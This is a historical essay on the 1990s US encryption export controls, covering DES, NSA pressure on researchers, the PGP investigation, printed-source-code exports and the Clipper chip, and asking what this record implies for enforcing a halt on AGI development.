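# The 1990s fight over encryption exports and the belief that software cannot be controlled

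## Encryption, export law and the claim drawn from them

Encryption turns a readable message into one that only the holder of the right key can read. Soldiers and diplomats have used it for centuries, and until the 1970s governments were almost the only users of its advanced forms. Computers then made these available to banks, software companies and private citizens. The United States tried to slow the spread, mainly by treating encryption as a weapon under its export laws, but had largely given up by 2000. The public part of the dispute, in the 1990s, is called the Crypto Wars.

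Many technologists concluded from this episode that nobody can restrict software. Some early writers on AI risk then applied this lesson to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most intellectual work that people can do. They reasoned that if the United States could not keep a few pages of mathematics from spreading, no government could enforce a halt to AGI. Whether the encryption case supports that conclusion depends on how far the controls failed and how closely an AI system resembles an encryption program. Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015), in *Doomed to Repeat History?*, conclude that the arguments for strong encryption had won by the autumn of 1999. Their conclusion is about the policy debate and leaves open what the controls achieved while they lasted.

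### Keys, public keys and source code

Encryption uses a secret value, called the key, to turn readable text (plaintext) into scrambled text (ciphertext). If the method is sound, an attacker without the key can do no better than try every possible key. Each bit added to the key's length doubles the number of possible keys, and so doubles the time needed to try them all. A 56-bit key has about 72 quadrillion possible values, and a 64-bit key has 256 times as many. Encryption counts as strong when an attacker could not try every key with any computing power available at the time, so a key length that is strong in one decade may be weak two decades later.

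In older systems, the sender and receiver had to agree on a shared key beforehand. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way round this, called public-key cryptography. Each person has two linked keys, one public and one private. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message to that person, but only the private key can decrypt it. A year later Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) described a practical version, known by their initials as RSA.

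In a toy example, Alice picks two prime numbers, 2 and 11, and keeps them secret. She publishes their product, 22, along with the number 3. Bob wants to send her the number 4. He cubes it to get 64, divides by 22 and sends the remainder, 20. Alice has a private number, 7. She raises 20 to the seventh power, divides by 22 and gets a remainder of 4, Bob's message. She found the 7 from her two primes: (2 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 10, and 3 × 7 = 21 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 10. An eavesdropper who splits 22 into 2 and 11 can find the 7 the same way, so this key protects nothing. With primes of a hundred digits or more, nobody in 1977 knew how to split the product quickly enough to be useful.

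Bob's step takes one line of Python, `pow(4, 3, 22)`, which gives 20. That line is source code, the form of a program that people write and read. Other software translates it into the instructions that a machine runs. Most software companies sold only the machine form and kept the source code as a trade secret. Officials can control a packaged program by licensing or prosecuting its manufacturer. Source code is harder to control because it is text, which a person can print in a book or post on a website, and anyone with a computer and some skill can turn it back into a working program.

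### Encryption on the munitions list

*The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) describes the two branches of American export law. The Commerce Department handled goods with both civilian and military uses. The State Department handled munitions, under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). In the decades after the Second World War, nearly all buyers of cryptography were governments and armed forces, so the State Department put all cryptography on the munitions list, whatever its strength or purpose. The department's main adviser on cryptography was the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and deciphers foreign communications and protects the government's own.

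Hardly anyone objected at first. Few people outside government used encryption, as the historian Foley points out in *Regulating Contested Reality* (2019). The rules became a problem when companies wanted to sell it. Because encryption counted as a munition, each sale abroad needed a government licence, and the application had to name the final customer. Firms that sold through resellers often did not know who that was. A decision could take weeks or months.

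The two branches also differed in what officials had to consider. For civilian goods, Congress recommended in 1969 that they take into account foreign availability, meaning whether the buyer could get the same thing elsewhere. The munitions rules had no such provision, so officials could block an export they thought unwise even if the refusal would achieve nothing.

The rules covered devices and technical data about them. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), officials applied them to talks at open scientific meetings inside the United States because foreigners could hear the talks. Lawyers call the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the country a deemed export. On that reading, a lecture in New York State could count as an arms export, as one NSA employee argued in 1977.

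### The 56-bit standard

The NSA's first large intervention in civilian cryptography concerned an IBM encryption product. In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, a federal agency, invited companies to propose a method for encrypting unclassified government data. IBM had one to offer, descended from a system called Lucifer that was first used commercially in a British bank's cash dispensers.

According to the NSA's declassified internal history of the Cold War, staff disagreed over whether to help. A good public standard might protect foreign governments and drug traffickers. But the agency had recently discovered that the Soviet Union was intercepting American telephone traffic on a large scale, which was a reason for better protection at home. It decided to help and to limit the damage. A single influential standard might drive out competing methods, leaving the agency fewer systems to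 worry about. Its specialists worked with IBM to strengthen the method against every attack except trying all the keys. They also pressed IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and the two sides settled on 56.

The resulting Data Encryption Standard (DES) took effect in 1977 amid accusations that the NSA had weakened it. In its *Unclassified Summary* (1978), the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence cleared the agency of tampering with the design but noted that the NSA had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient". Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director from 1977, said in 1979 that the charge of weakening the standard was totally false. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), who interviewed Inman for *Stanford Magazine*, calls his statements misleading if not incorrect, given the declassified history. Sources also disagree on the length of IBM's original key, which the National Research Council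 gives as 128 bits.

In August 1976 the Bureau held a workshop on how much protection a 56-bit key gave. Its officials said that their existing machines would need 17,000 years to try every key. Most participants thought that a special-purpose machine costing $10 to $12 million would take two to ten years to build and would then need six months to ten years to try them all. One scientist argued that by 1990 a $72 million machine could do it in a day. Inman later told Corrigan-Gibbs that the aim was a level of security that would hold against a company's competitors but not against a country making a dedicated effort. So the key length was a control built into the product. But the method was public, and Foley notes that foreign companies could build their own versions. By the early 1990s DES was the most widely used encryption method in the world, and the NSA knew that it was in wide use abroad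 despite the export restrictions.

### Researchers and the NSA

Controlling what academics wrote proved harder. In July 1977 J. A. Meyer, a member of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), wrote to warn the institute that publishing and presenting work on cryptography might break the arms-export rules. The IEEE had published Hellman's papers. Meyer gave only his home address, but journalists at *Science* found that he worked for the NSA. The Senate committee concluded that he had written on his own initiative. According to the agency's history, he had already been pushing the idea of applying the export rules to such work inside the NSA, where it was one of several under discussion for keeping cryptography from going public.

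Hellman took the threat seriously. In SciLogs' *The Professor vs. the NSA*, he recalls a possible penalty of about five years in jail. Stanford's lawyer told him that publication was lawful, but that if a court disagreed, the university could not serve the sentence for him. At the symposium in October, Hellman presented two of his students' papers while the students stood beside him on stage, because the lawyer thought a tenured professor could survive a long court case better than a student could. The government took no action, and by 1980, according to Foley, the Justice Department had concluded that the arms rules were unconstitutional when applied to publications.

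Officials also used patent law to keep encryption secret. In 1978 the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, to keep his encryption device secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. Both orders caused an outcry, and the government withdrew them before the end of the year.

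Inman first sought a new law. His lawyers drafted a bill for a board that could restrict sensitive cryptographic material for up to five years, with prison for offenders, but it failed because Congress and the White House were moving away from such controls. He then turned to persuasion, visiting Berkeley and other campuses, and in January 1979 he gave the first public speech by any NSA director. A study group under the American Council on Education worked out a compromise, which Wallerstein (1982) describes in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*. Under this arrangement, which required no one to take part or comply, authors could send a paper to the NSA when they sent it to a journal. The agency could ask for changes, giving its reasons as far as it could. An author who objected could go to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA director and three by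 the president's science adviser.

By 1982, about 46 papers had gone through this process. The NSA saw a security problem in two, and the parties settled both cases. Hellman voted for the scheme. Davida was the only member of the study group to oppose it, partly because he feared that a voluntary system would become compulsory. Wallerstein doubted that the scheme would transfer easily to other fields, because cryptography then had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another, and produced fewer than 100 papers a year. It is unclear how long the scheme lasted. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it ran for about a decade and then "fell apart" as uses for cryptography multiplied, but in 1996 the National Research Council described it as still in effect.

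The government's other means of control was research funding. From 1977 the National Science Foundation, which pays for much American basic research, let the NSA comment on cryptography proposals but kept the final decision for itself. The NSA's reviewers had passed Rivest's application without comment because its wording was too general for them to see the threat in it, and he used the grant to develop RSA. In 1980 the NSA objected to new proposals from Adleman and Rivest and offered to fund such work itself. Adleman feared that it would then classify his results. The White House ruled that both agencies would continue to fund the field. Adleman got his grant from the Foundation, on condition that he report anything that might need classifying and delay publication for up to 60 days while officials reviewed it.

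### Control of research went first

In *Securing Medical Research* (2012), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier drew on this history to advise virologists who were arguing over whether to publish dangerous work on bird flu. He wrote that the NSA's control of research "worked for a while". In the 1980s the agency gave up on classifying results because an international research community had formed, and its hold on American funding for one branch of codebreaking merely moved that branch to Europe and Asia. Control of products lasted longer because the computer industry was centred on the United States, and the government abandoned it only in the 1990s. In Schneier's account, export law kept encryption out of Microsoft Windows for over a decade, although products from other countries filled the gap.

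Diffie and Landau tell the story in the same order. They call the attempt to control research a dramatic failure. Although Diffie had every reason to think badly of the controls, they write that export control of products "proved remarkably effective". It worked in the United States as well as abroad, because companies that sold around the world did not want to build a strong and a weak version of every product. They conclude that a fifty-year policy succeeded for forty years.

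It is odd, then, that this history became the standard proof that controlling software is hopeless. This happened partly because "hopeless" can mean several things.

### Three claims in one

The futility claim, the belief that nobody can restrict software, combines three statements: that nobody can recall copies, that nobody can stop people from writing software, and that controls do not even delay its spread. Each needs different evidence, and a person can accept one and reject the others.

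Copying a program costs almost nothing, and one surviving copy is enough to make a million more. When the inventors of RSA offered their report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, 7,000 people asked for it, and no agency could have collected those reports again. The usual example from the 1990s is PGP, an email encryption program that spread abroad after its release in 1991. A counterexample to the claim that software cannot be controlled would be a program or paper that circulated freely and then became hard to obtain because officials acted. There is no such case from the 1970s. Senate investigators looked into a rumour that a university had pulled published material from its library shelves under pressure from the NSA, and found that no university had done so.

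This part of the claim is strong but narrow, since it applies only after release. In AI, the equivalent of copying a program is copying a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. Anyone who has the weights can run the model if they have enough compute, the processing power used to train or run AI models. An ordinary personal computer could run PGP, but the largest AI models need far more compute, so few people may be able to use a copy even if nobody can recall it.

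The claim about authors gains support when someone publishes against official wishes and goes unpunished, as Hellman did with his talk, or when outsiders discover what the authorities are keeping secret, as happened with RSA. According to the NSA's history, government cryptographers had discovered the RSA technique five years earlier and still regarded it as secret when Rivest published. Evidence against the claim would be authors who kept quiet or changed subject, and companies that dropped a product. There is some evidence of this kind, since Hellman's students did not give their own talks and American firms built less encryption than they knew how to build. The voluntary review is weak evidence either way, because the NSA asked for so few changes that it rarely met an unwilling author.

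The record suggests that the kind of author matters. A professor can claim a right to free speech and go to the newspapers, while a company has foreign sales to protect and a legal department that wants to avoid trouble. Anyone who applies the precedent to AGI therefore has to say who would build it. If only a few firms can afford the computing it requires, IBM is a better comparison than Hellman.

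The statement about delay probably matters most for a halt to AGI, since a halt that delayed AGI by ten years might be worth having even if it then failed. It is also the statement people most often skip. After talking to senior officials, a National Research Council committee listed delaying the spread of strong encryption as one of the two primary purposes of the export controls, so its eventual spread is a poor test of whether they worked. Foreign products that immediately replaced the missing American ones and worked as well would be better evidence that the controls caused no delay, as would uptake that was no slower with the controls than without them. A product that customers wanted and engineers could build, but that export law alone held up, would be evidence that the controls did cause delay. Schneier's example of Windows may be such a case.

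The forty successful years that Diffie and Landau count are weaker evidence that the controls delayed the spread of encryption than they look, because for most of that time very few people outside government wanted it. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that uptake was much slower than he had feared because "You had a supply but no demand for it." A fair test has to focus on the years when there was real demand, which for the mass market mostly means the 1990s.

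Even if export controls clearly delayed the spread of encryption in the 1990s, that lesson would apply only partly to AGI. The NSA could succeed if most of the world's messages stayed readable, even if a few determined users got foreign software. People who want to halt AGI usually fear that a single project could do the damage, so they need a control that stops even the most capable and determined developer, the sort of person the encryption controls were worst at stopping.

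## The PGP case, 1991 to 1999

Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, is a free program for encrypting email. Phil Zimmermann, a software engineer in Boulder, Colorado, released it in June 1991, and it soon spread abroad without an export licence. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and then dropped the case without charging anyone.

### A Senate bill and a hurried release

Zimmermann's main technical difficulty was arithmetic. RSA works on numbers of a hundred digits or more, but the processor in a 1980s home computer could multiply only numbers of a few digits, so a program had to do long multiplication, and do it fast. In November 1986 the programmer Charlie Merritt, who had already made RSA run on an even smaller machine, spent a week in Boulder teaching Zimmermann how. The journalist Simson Garfinkel reports in *My Secret Life with Phil Zimmermann* that Merritt thought Zimmermann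 knew "95 percent of what I knew" by the end of the week.

According to the *PGP FAQ*, a guide for users, technical articles on public-key encryption had been legally available around the world for years, and any competent programmer could have used them to write a working program.

Zimmermann had still not finished in 1991, when the Senate took up Bill 266, an anti-crime measure. The bill included a sentence on encryption at the insistence of Senator Joseph Biden. The text, which is on the website of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group, stated "the sense of Congress" that makers of communications equipment and providers of communications services should ensure that the government could obtain the plain text of messages when the law authorised it. Such a clause expresses an opinion and is not legally binding, but Garfinkel reports that many readers took it for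 a ban on any encryption that the FBI could not break.

Zimmermann took the clause as a warning of what might follow. In *Author's preface to the book*, Zimmermann (1995) describes racing to release the program "before it became illegal to publish software of this type". He gave it away so that people would have it before the government could suppress it, or, as he put it in Brookings' *How Joe Biden accidentally helped us all e-mail in private*, to "change the facts on the ground". He missed five mortgage payments while writing it. The clause failed shortly after the release, a defeat he credits to protests by civil-liberties groups. If his account is right, the bill did not restrict encryption and led him to release PGP sooner.

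Zimmermann (2001) describes the program's release in *PGP Marks 10 Year Anniversary*. On 5 June 1991 he sent it to two friends. Allan Hoeltje posted it on Peacenet, an internet provider for peace activists that was accessible worldwide. Kelly Goen uploaded it to many bulletin boards, which people dialled into by telephone, and posted it to a source code newsgroup on Usenet, a discussion system whose machines relayed messages to one another, including across borders. At Zimmermann's request, Goen marked the Usenet posting "US only". The label was only advisory and had little effect, though Zimmermann had believed that it controlled where the posting went.

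Copies of PGP probably left the country within days, given how Peacenet and Usenet worked, but the exact timing is hard to establish. *Liason's editorial about PGP*, which appeared on a site supporting Zimmermann's legal defence, claims that word of the program reached the far ends of the network within hours. The source is partisan, and its claim is about news of the program rather than copies.

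### How PGP protects a message

RSA is slow, so encrypting a long message with it directly would take too much time on a home computer. PGP uses RSA only for two short numbers and leaves the message itself to a faster method of the older, shared-key kind. Suppose that Bob is writing to Alice. In the versions of the mid-1990s, Bob's copy of PGP does the following:

1. It computes a digest of the message, a number of fixed length that changes if anyone alters the text, and encrypts the digest with Bob's private key. The result is his signature.
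2. It compresses the message and signature together to save space.
3. It makes up a random key for this message alone, called the session key, and uses it to encrypt the compressed text with a cipher named IDEA.
4. It encrypts the session key with Alice's public key and sends it along with the rest.

Alice's copy of PGP reverses the process. It uses her private key to recover the session key, then uses the session key to decrypt the text. Next, it uses Bob's public key to turn his signature back into the digest. If this matches the digest it computes from the decrypted message, the message came from the holder of Bob's private key and nobody changed it on the way.

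In the toy example of the previous section, Bob's 4 would be the session key. The same numbers (22 and 3 public, 7 private) can also be used to sign a message. Suppose Alice signs a reply whose digest is 5. She raises 5 to the seventh power, which gives 78,125, divides by 22 and sends the remainder, 3. Anyone can cube 3 to get 27, divide by 22 and get the remainder 5, which matches the digest, but only someone who knows the 7 could have produced the 3.

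Bob still needs to know that a key really belongs to Alice. From version 2.0, PGP let users sign one another's keys, so Bob could accept a key because people he trusted had vouched for it. Nobody had to issue keys centrally, which suited activists and meant that officials could not stop the system by closing or licensing one office.

The first version of PGP ran on ordinary PCs, and version 2.0 also ran on Unix systems and on Commodore Amiga and Atari home computers.

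The version of PGP that began circulating in June 1991 did not have strong encryption, however. Instead of IDEA, it used Bass-O-Matic, a cipher Zimmermann had designed himself, which according to Garfinkel was not secure. But Zimmermann had also released the source code, so other programmers could replace the weak parts. Volunteers from several countries did so over the next year, and in September 1992 they released version 2.0 in about ten languages. By late 1994 Zimmermann wrote that very little of his original code was left, mostly the routines for long arithmetic. Publishing the source code had therefore both made PGP easy to copy and brought in authors from outside the United States.

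The NSA seems to have seen this danger. In *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary*, Zimmermann (2021) recalls a 2004 conversation with Robert Morris Sr., who had retired from the agency. Morris told him that the NSA had been particularly worried that the source code would teach many people how to write strong public-key software. This account relies on Zimmermann's memory of Morris's remark, but it fits the agency's earlier efforts to influence what researchers published.

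### RSA's patent

Inside the United States, the obstacle to using PGP was a patent rather than export law. MIT owned the patent on RSA and had licensed it to RSA Data Security, a company founded by RSA's three inventors. According to *Cypher Wars*, a 1994 report in *Wired*, Zimmermann asked the company's president, James Bidzos, for a free licence before he released the program. Bidzos refused because he had sold licences to other firms and did not want to undercut them. After PGP's release, he pressed universities and online services such as CompuServe and America Online to remove it.

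Zimmermann promised the company's lawyers that he would stop distributing PGP. He kept to the wording of the promise, if not its spirit. In March 1993, at a California conference that FBI agents also attended, he invited Garfinkel to his hotel room. A third man handed Garfinkel a floppy disk to copy while Zimmermann explained that what they were doing was technically illegal because of the patent.

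The American patent did not bind programmers abroad, who kept working on PGP and released version 2.3a from New Zealand. *Where to get PGP* (1994), a list that circulated online, described it as available on thousands of bulletin boards and internet archives. MIT then found a way to settle the dispute. RSA Data Security had published a set of RSA routines that were free for non-commercial use. Zimmermann replaced his own routines with these, and by May 1994 a test version of the now legal program was available through MIT. Businesses could buy a commercial version from ViaCrypt, a small Phoenix firm that had licensed the code from Zimmermann in 1993.

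### The investigation

The US Customs Service took an interest in PGP soon after the release of version 2.0. By Zimmermann's account, the government held that the program's spread overseas had broken the export rules. He maintained throughout the investigation that he had not posted it himself, according to IEEE Cipher's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996). His lawyer, Philip Dubois, told The Irish Times (*Zimmermann case dropped*) that his client had never intentionally exported PGP and had given it to friends as a political statement.

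In 2021, Zimmermann wrote that he had hoped people would use PGP worldwide, especially those with reason to fear their own governments. He had not said so during the investigation because prosecutors could have used it as evidence of intent. His statements from that period are therefore weak evidence of what he intended. The "US only" label could have been an honest attempt to obey the law or a precaution. His account of misunderstanding Usenet dates from 2001, when he no longer faced prosecution.

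The investigation frightened other people too. Prosecutors were also looking at a second person, whom the defence lawyers declined to identify. Zimmermann thanked his volunteers in the 1995 book but left out Hal Finney, who had worked on version 2.0. He later explained that naming Finney was unsafe because Finney lived in the United States, "within easy reach of US prosecutors".

On 11 January 1996 the US Attorney's Office in San Jose told Dubois that it would not prosecute. Dubois (1996) reproduced the letter and the office's press statement in *News Release*. The office gave no reason in either, so he could only guess. He suggested that Zimmermann might have broken no law, or that the government might not have wanted to risk a ruling that posting software on an American site was not an export, or that the export law was unconstitutional. The government might also have wanted to avoid a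 public argument about whether citizens have a right to communicate in private.

Both sides warned people not to read too much into the decision. A message to the cypherpunks, a network of programmers who promoted encryption as a defence against state power, collected the press reports under the heading *Re: Zimmermann case is dropped* (1996). In one report, the prosecutor, William Keane, said the decision "shouldn't be interpreted as meaning anything" and cautioned people against concluding that the internet was now free for export. Dubois agreed that exporting encryption software was still illegal and that anyone who did it would probably be prosecuted. The Libertarian Party complained in *Government must end attacks on electronic privacy* (1996) that nobody yet knew whether posting such software online broke the export rules.

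The PGP case set no legal precedent because no court ruled on it. The rulings on source code came from other people's lawsuits. Uncertainty about what was legal to export may have served the government. Kehl and colleagues report that John Gilmore of the EFF argued in 1994 that officials benefited from leaving the limits unclear, because people who had the right to export feared they did not and held back.

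The case made PGP famous. Zimmermann wrote in 1994 that PGP's "forbidden" flavour had made it more popular and that the government had inadvertently helped it spread.

Testifying to the Senate in June 1996, Zimmermann conceded that encryption could help criminals hide their activities, but said that "we still can't stop this from happening in a free market global economy" (*Zimmermann's Senate testimony*, 1996). Kehl and colleagues quote a more famous line from his 1996 testimony, that trying to stop it is "like trying to legislate the tides and the weather". He based his argument on the market rather than on PGP's escape. Cheap computers, modems and digital phones were spreading, he said, and all these devices would use encryption. He was predicting what manufacturers would build, and the export rules had more power over manufacturers than over anyone else.

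### Exporting PGP as a book

While prosecutors were still investigating him, Zimmermann tried to export PGP legally. In 1995 MIT Press published *PGP Source Code and Internals*, which printed the whole program so that readers could scan it into a computer. He reasoned that the government would find it politically difficult to ban the export of a book that anyone could find in a library. The State Department had already decided that the munitions rules did not cover another book containing encryption source code, Bruce Schneier's *Applied Cryptography*. But when the engineer Phil Karn asked about a disk holding the same code, the department ruled that it was a controlled munition.

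Zimmermann applied for the same release for his own book. According to *new source of PGP sourcecode* (Hortmann, 1995), the foreword warned that the book might not be exportable without it, but international booksellers did not seem to care. Michael Hortmann, a mathematician at the University of Bremen, had his students scan a copy, and software turned the 150 megabytes of page images into text. Hortmann expected a partly automatic check to catch most of the errors and the compiler, which translates source code for the machine, to reject the rest. He planned to keep every intermediate file to prove that the code came from a book and not from an illegal download. Stewart (1997) mentioned that a German university had completed such a scan.

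At the end of 1996 the Commerce Department took over export control of commercial encryption. *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), issued by its Bureau of Export Administration, left printed books of encryption source code outside the export rules but kept the same code under them if it was on a diskette or CD-ROM. The bureau said it controlled encryption software for its "functional capacity to encrypt information" and not for any ideas it conveyed. Unlike a book, a disk can go straight into a computer. Officials knew that scanners weakened this distinction, and they reserved the option of controlling printed code that a machine could read.

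The exemption still stood in June 1997, when Zimmermann's company, PGP Inc., printed the source code of version 5.0 in 12 volumes totaling more than 6,000 pages. Ståle Schumacher, a Norwegian who ran the international PGP website, and other activists bought a set and took it to Norway. Green (1997), in *Re: New PGP signatures*, passed on their appeal for proofreaders outside the United States. Each proofreader would get 100 pages and need software to process the error-correcting code printed on each page. Financial Cryptography's *Historical copy of PGP 5.0i for sale* (2008) says the work involved more than 70 people and took over 1,000 hours in total. A team finished the last pages in a tent at a hackers' festival in the Netherlands that August, and the code then went up on the University of Oslo's website. Farber (1997), in *Encryption detour discovered from PC week*, passed on a press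 report that called the episode a perfect demonstration of the holes in American policy.

The next version took far less work. Camphausen (1998), in *Surprisingly fast PGP5.5(i) scanning and proofreading*, asked how the source code of version 5.5 had appeared so suddenly. Teun Nijssen of Tilburg University replied that he and Schumacher had scanned and proofread the code alone between Christmas and 5 January, in roughly 100 hours. A scanner with an automatic feeder had handled about 10,000 pages, including some 3,000 that they threw away and scanned again. PGP Inc. had printed the books in clearer type, with visible marks for tabs and repeated spaces, and new repair software caught most of the errors. Nijssen needed between half an hour and four hours to correct 100 pages.

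Yet people abroad could get the program without the books. The Irish Times, in *Publish and be scanned*, reported that MIT's electronic version of PGP 5.0 was already on a Dutch server, presumably after an illegal export, while the Norwegian group was still working through the paper. The scanners produced a copy that people could use and distribute without worrying about the law. PGP Inc. insisted on this distinction in its licence for *PGP International Freeware, Version 5.0 (Source Code Version)* (1997), which granted rights only in code that came directly from the company's printed books and required foreigners who sent in improvements to state that its staff had not helped them. IEEE Cipher's *PGP 5.0 Source Code Exported* (1997) pointed out that it was unclear whether the courts would accept the book route. The controls still influenced what a law-abiding company did, but by 1998 two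 people could get round them legally in less than two weeks.

### Copies, authors and users

Of the three parts of the futility claim, the PGP case most clearly supports the one about recalling copies. A patent holder and federal prosecutors both pressured PGP's distributors, but far more copies existed when the case ended than when it began.

PGP also supports the claim that authors cannot be stopped, but only under the conditions of this case. The mathematics was public, the work took one person's savings and spare equipment, and capable volunteers lived in countries beyond the prosecutors' reach. The Americans involved were easier to influence. Zimmermann gave up open distribution and hid his aims, and Finney's name stayed out of print. American pressure still failed because others could take over the work at almost no cost.

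PGP proves much less about delay, because few people used it. A 1996 news report, *Zimmermann trying to retrieve rights to PGP from ViaCrypt*, described it as a brand name among privacy activists and computer hackers and said it had a small following in companies. In *Why I Wrote PGP*, Zimmermann wished that people would routinely encrypt all their email, and compared encryption to envelopes, which arouse no suspicion because everyone uses them. PGP became the most widely used program for encrypting email, but most people sent their email unencrypted.

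Few Americans used PGP, more likely because it was hard to use than because of export law. The law did not directly stop them, since they could legally encrypt within the country. From 1994 they also had a version free of patent trouble. In a comment on the Financial Cryptography article, James Donald, who had written encryption software, recalled that the cypherpunks built many tools "only to realize that no one wanted cryptographic tools". He thought that encryption would spread only as an invisible part of programs that people already used for something else.

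If Donald was right, the programs that mattered most were those that large software companies sold to the general public, and the export rules directly affected these companies. Kehl and colleagues quote Alan Davidson, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy and Technology, who told Congress that criminals and hostile governments could get the strongest encryption while law-abiding people still lacked it in mass-market products. He was arguing against the controls, but his testimony is also evidence that they may have held back ordinary people's use of encryption for years after PGP had spread abroad.

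## How the export limits were set and abandoned, 1992 to 2000

Unlike the volunteers who worked on PGP, large software companies had products to sell, and from 1992 their chances of selling encryption abroad depended mainly on the length of the key. The limit for easy export started at 40 bits. Over the next several years, officials repeatedly offered to raise it for companies that would build in a way for the government to read their customers' messages. By January 2000, companies could sell products with keys of any length to most foreign customers.

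### The 40-bit arrangement

After Representative Mel Levine of California introduced a bill to allow free export of any commercially available encryption program, the NSA accepted a compromise. Reason's *Code Words* (1992) reports that on 17 July 1992 the Bush administration reached an agreement with the Software Publishers Association, a trade group. Companies could export mass-market programs with little trouble if the programs used RC2 or RC4, two ciphers owned by RSA Data Security, with a 40-bit key. They still needed the NSA's permission to export other encryption methods, but they could meet the agency twice a year to ask for looser rules.

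Reason describes the earlier rules as a near-total ban, which overstates how much changed in 1992. The National Research Council lists several earlier relaxations. From 1983, for instance, an exporter could supply several customers under one licence, and from 1990 officials would consider mass-market programs case by case for release from the munitions list. In 1992 companies gained a known rule. A program that met the conditions moved automatically to the Commerce Department's list, and the government reviewed the product once instead of approving every sale.

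Under the strict conditions, a program could not run both ciphers over the same data, and users had to be unable to alter the encryption or the key length. If the program used a public-key method such as RSA to send the key, the public number (22 in the toy example) could be at most 512 bits long. To check a product, the State Department sent the company test data and a random key. The company encrypted the data and returned the result, which had to match the known answer. The department described these requirements in a newsletter and could change them without asking for public comment.

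Software built only for banking or money transactions could have keys of any length, and American firms could usually get licences to equip their own foreign offices with stronger products. The 40-bit limit therefore mostly affected ordinary customers abroad. Critics of the deal told Garfinkel, in *NSA allows encryption*, that such a short key would give these customers a false sense of security.

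### What the extra bits were worth

A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. A 56-bit key has 16 more bits, so it has 2^16, or 65,536, times as many. A machine built to test 90 billion keys a second would take about 12 seconds to try every 40-bit key and about nine days to try every 56-bit key. On average, the attacker would find the key in half that time.

| Key length | Possible keys | Full search at 90 billion keys a second | Where the length appears in the policy |
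|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds | Easy export from 1992 |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 9 days | Export tied to key recovery from 1996, without that condition from 1998 |
| 64 bits | 18 quintillion | 6.5 years | International limit for mass-market products from 1998 |
| 80 bits | 1.2 septillion | About 430,000 years | The Clipper chip |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | About 10^20 years | Usual in online commerce by 1999 |

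A million of these machines could try every 56-bit key in under a second, but would need about 120 trillion years to try every 128-bit key. An agency with a large budget could therefore buy enough machines to break 56-bit keys, but for 128-bit keys it would need another way in, such as a mistake in the program or a stolen key.

Kehl and colleagues note that by the late 1990s, several well-publicised demonstrations had shown how easy it had become to break export-grade encryption. This weakened the government's offer of 56-bit keys, since customers had to expect that other people would soon be able to afford to search for the key too.

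### The Clipper chip

Export law did not cover sales inside the United States. In 1992 AT&T announced a device that fitted between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls with DES. Matt Blaze, who was a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories at the time, writes in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that officials worried criminals would use the device to defeat wiretaps, and that the NSA hurriedly drew up an alternative. AT&T agreed to adopt it, and in return the government promised to buy a significant number of the new devices, which cost over $1,000 each. AT&T recalled the DES model.

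The alternative was the Clipper chip, which the White House announced on 16 April 1993. It depended on key escrow, in which someone keeps a copy of each encryption key so that the authorities can obtain it. The factory gave every chip a serial number and its own permanent key, called the unit key. The government split a copy of each unit key into two shares and gave one to the Treasury Department and the other to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), formerly the National Bureau of Standards.

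Neither share revealed anything about the unit key without the other. If the key were only four bits, 1011, the random first share might be 0110. The second share has a 1 wherever the key and the first share differ and a 0 wherever they agree, so it would be 1101. Comparing the two shares in the same way gives back 1011. A clerk who stole only the first share would still have to consider all 16 possible keys, because each of them goes with some second share.

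An encrypted call and a wiretap on it then worked as follows:

1. The two telephones agreed on a session key of 80 bits for that call.
2. The caller's chip encrypted the session key with its unit key. It packed the result together with its serial number and a checksum, which let the other chip test whether the package was valid.
3. The chip encrypted the whole package, of 128 bits, with a "family key" common to all such chips, and sent it ahead of the conversation. This package was the law-enforcement access field.
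4. The receiving chip refused to decrypt anything until it had a valid field.
5. Police tapping the line recorded both the field and the call. They used the family key to open the field and read the serial number.
6. With legal authority for the wiretap, they took the serial number to the two agencies, combined the shares into the unit key, recovered the session key and decrypted the call.

The cipher, Skipjack, was a secret NSA design. The government invited a panel of outside experts to examine it, and they estimated that the cost of breaking Skipjack by trying every key would take 36 years to fall to what breaking DES cost in 1993. Skipjack's key is 24 bits longer than DES's, so the estimate assumes that the cost of computing halves every 18 months.

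Officials presented Clipper as a gain in privacy. NIST (1994) argued that most Americans who used telephones and fax machines had hardly any protection, and that nobody had to buy the new technology. For people whose calls anyone with a receiver could hear, the chip would have kept out everyone except the government. In a classified 1992 report, however, the FBI had warned that unregulated encryption would create "an electronic sanctuary" for criminals (quoted in Jarvis and Martin, *A Milestone in Encryption Control*). The bureau wanted to ban any encryption that the police could not decrypt at once. The Clinton administration left encryption legal and hoped that its own large orders would make Clipper the standard.

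Few people outside government liked the idea. NIST asked for comments in 1993 and received 320, of which two were favourable. In a poll the following March, 80 percent of Americans opposed the chip. Critics asked why a criminal would choose the one product that the police had announced they could decrypt, and Diffie objected that escrow brought back the trusted third party that public-key cryptography had made unnecessary. Few industry leaders supported the plan, contrary to Foley's account. A trade body for 26 large computer companies, including IBM and Apple, publicly criticised it within weeks, and Blaze says that AT&T was the only company that ever made a full product with the system.

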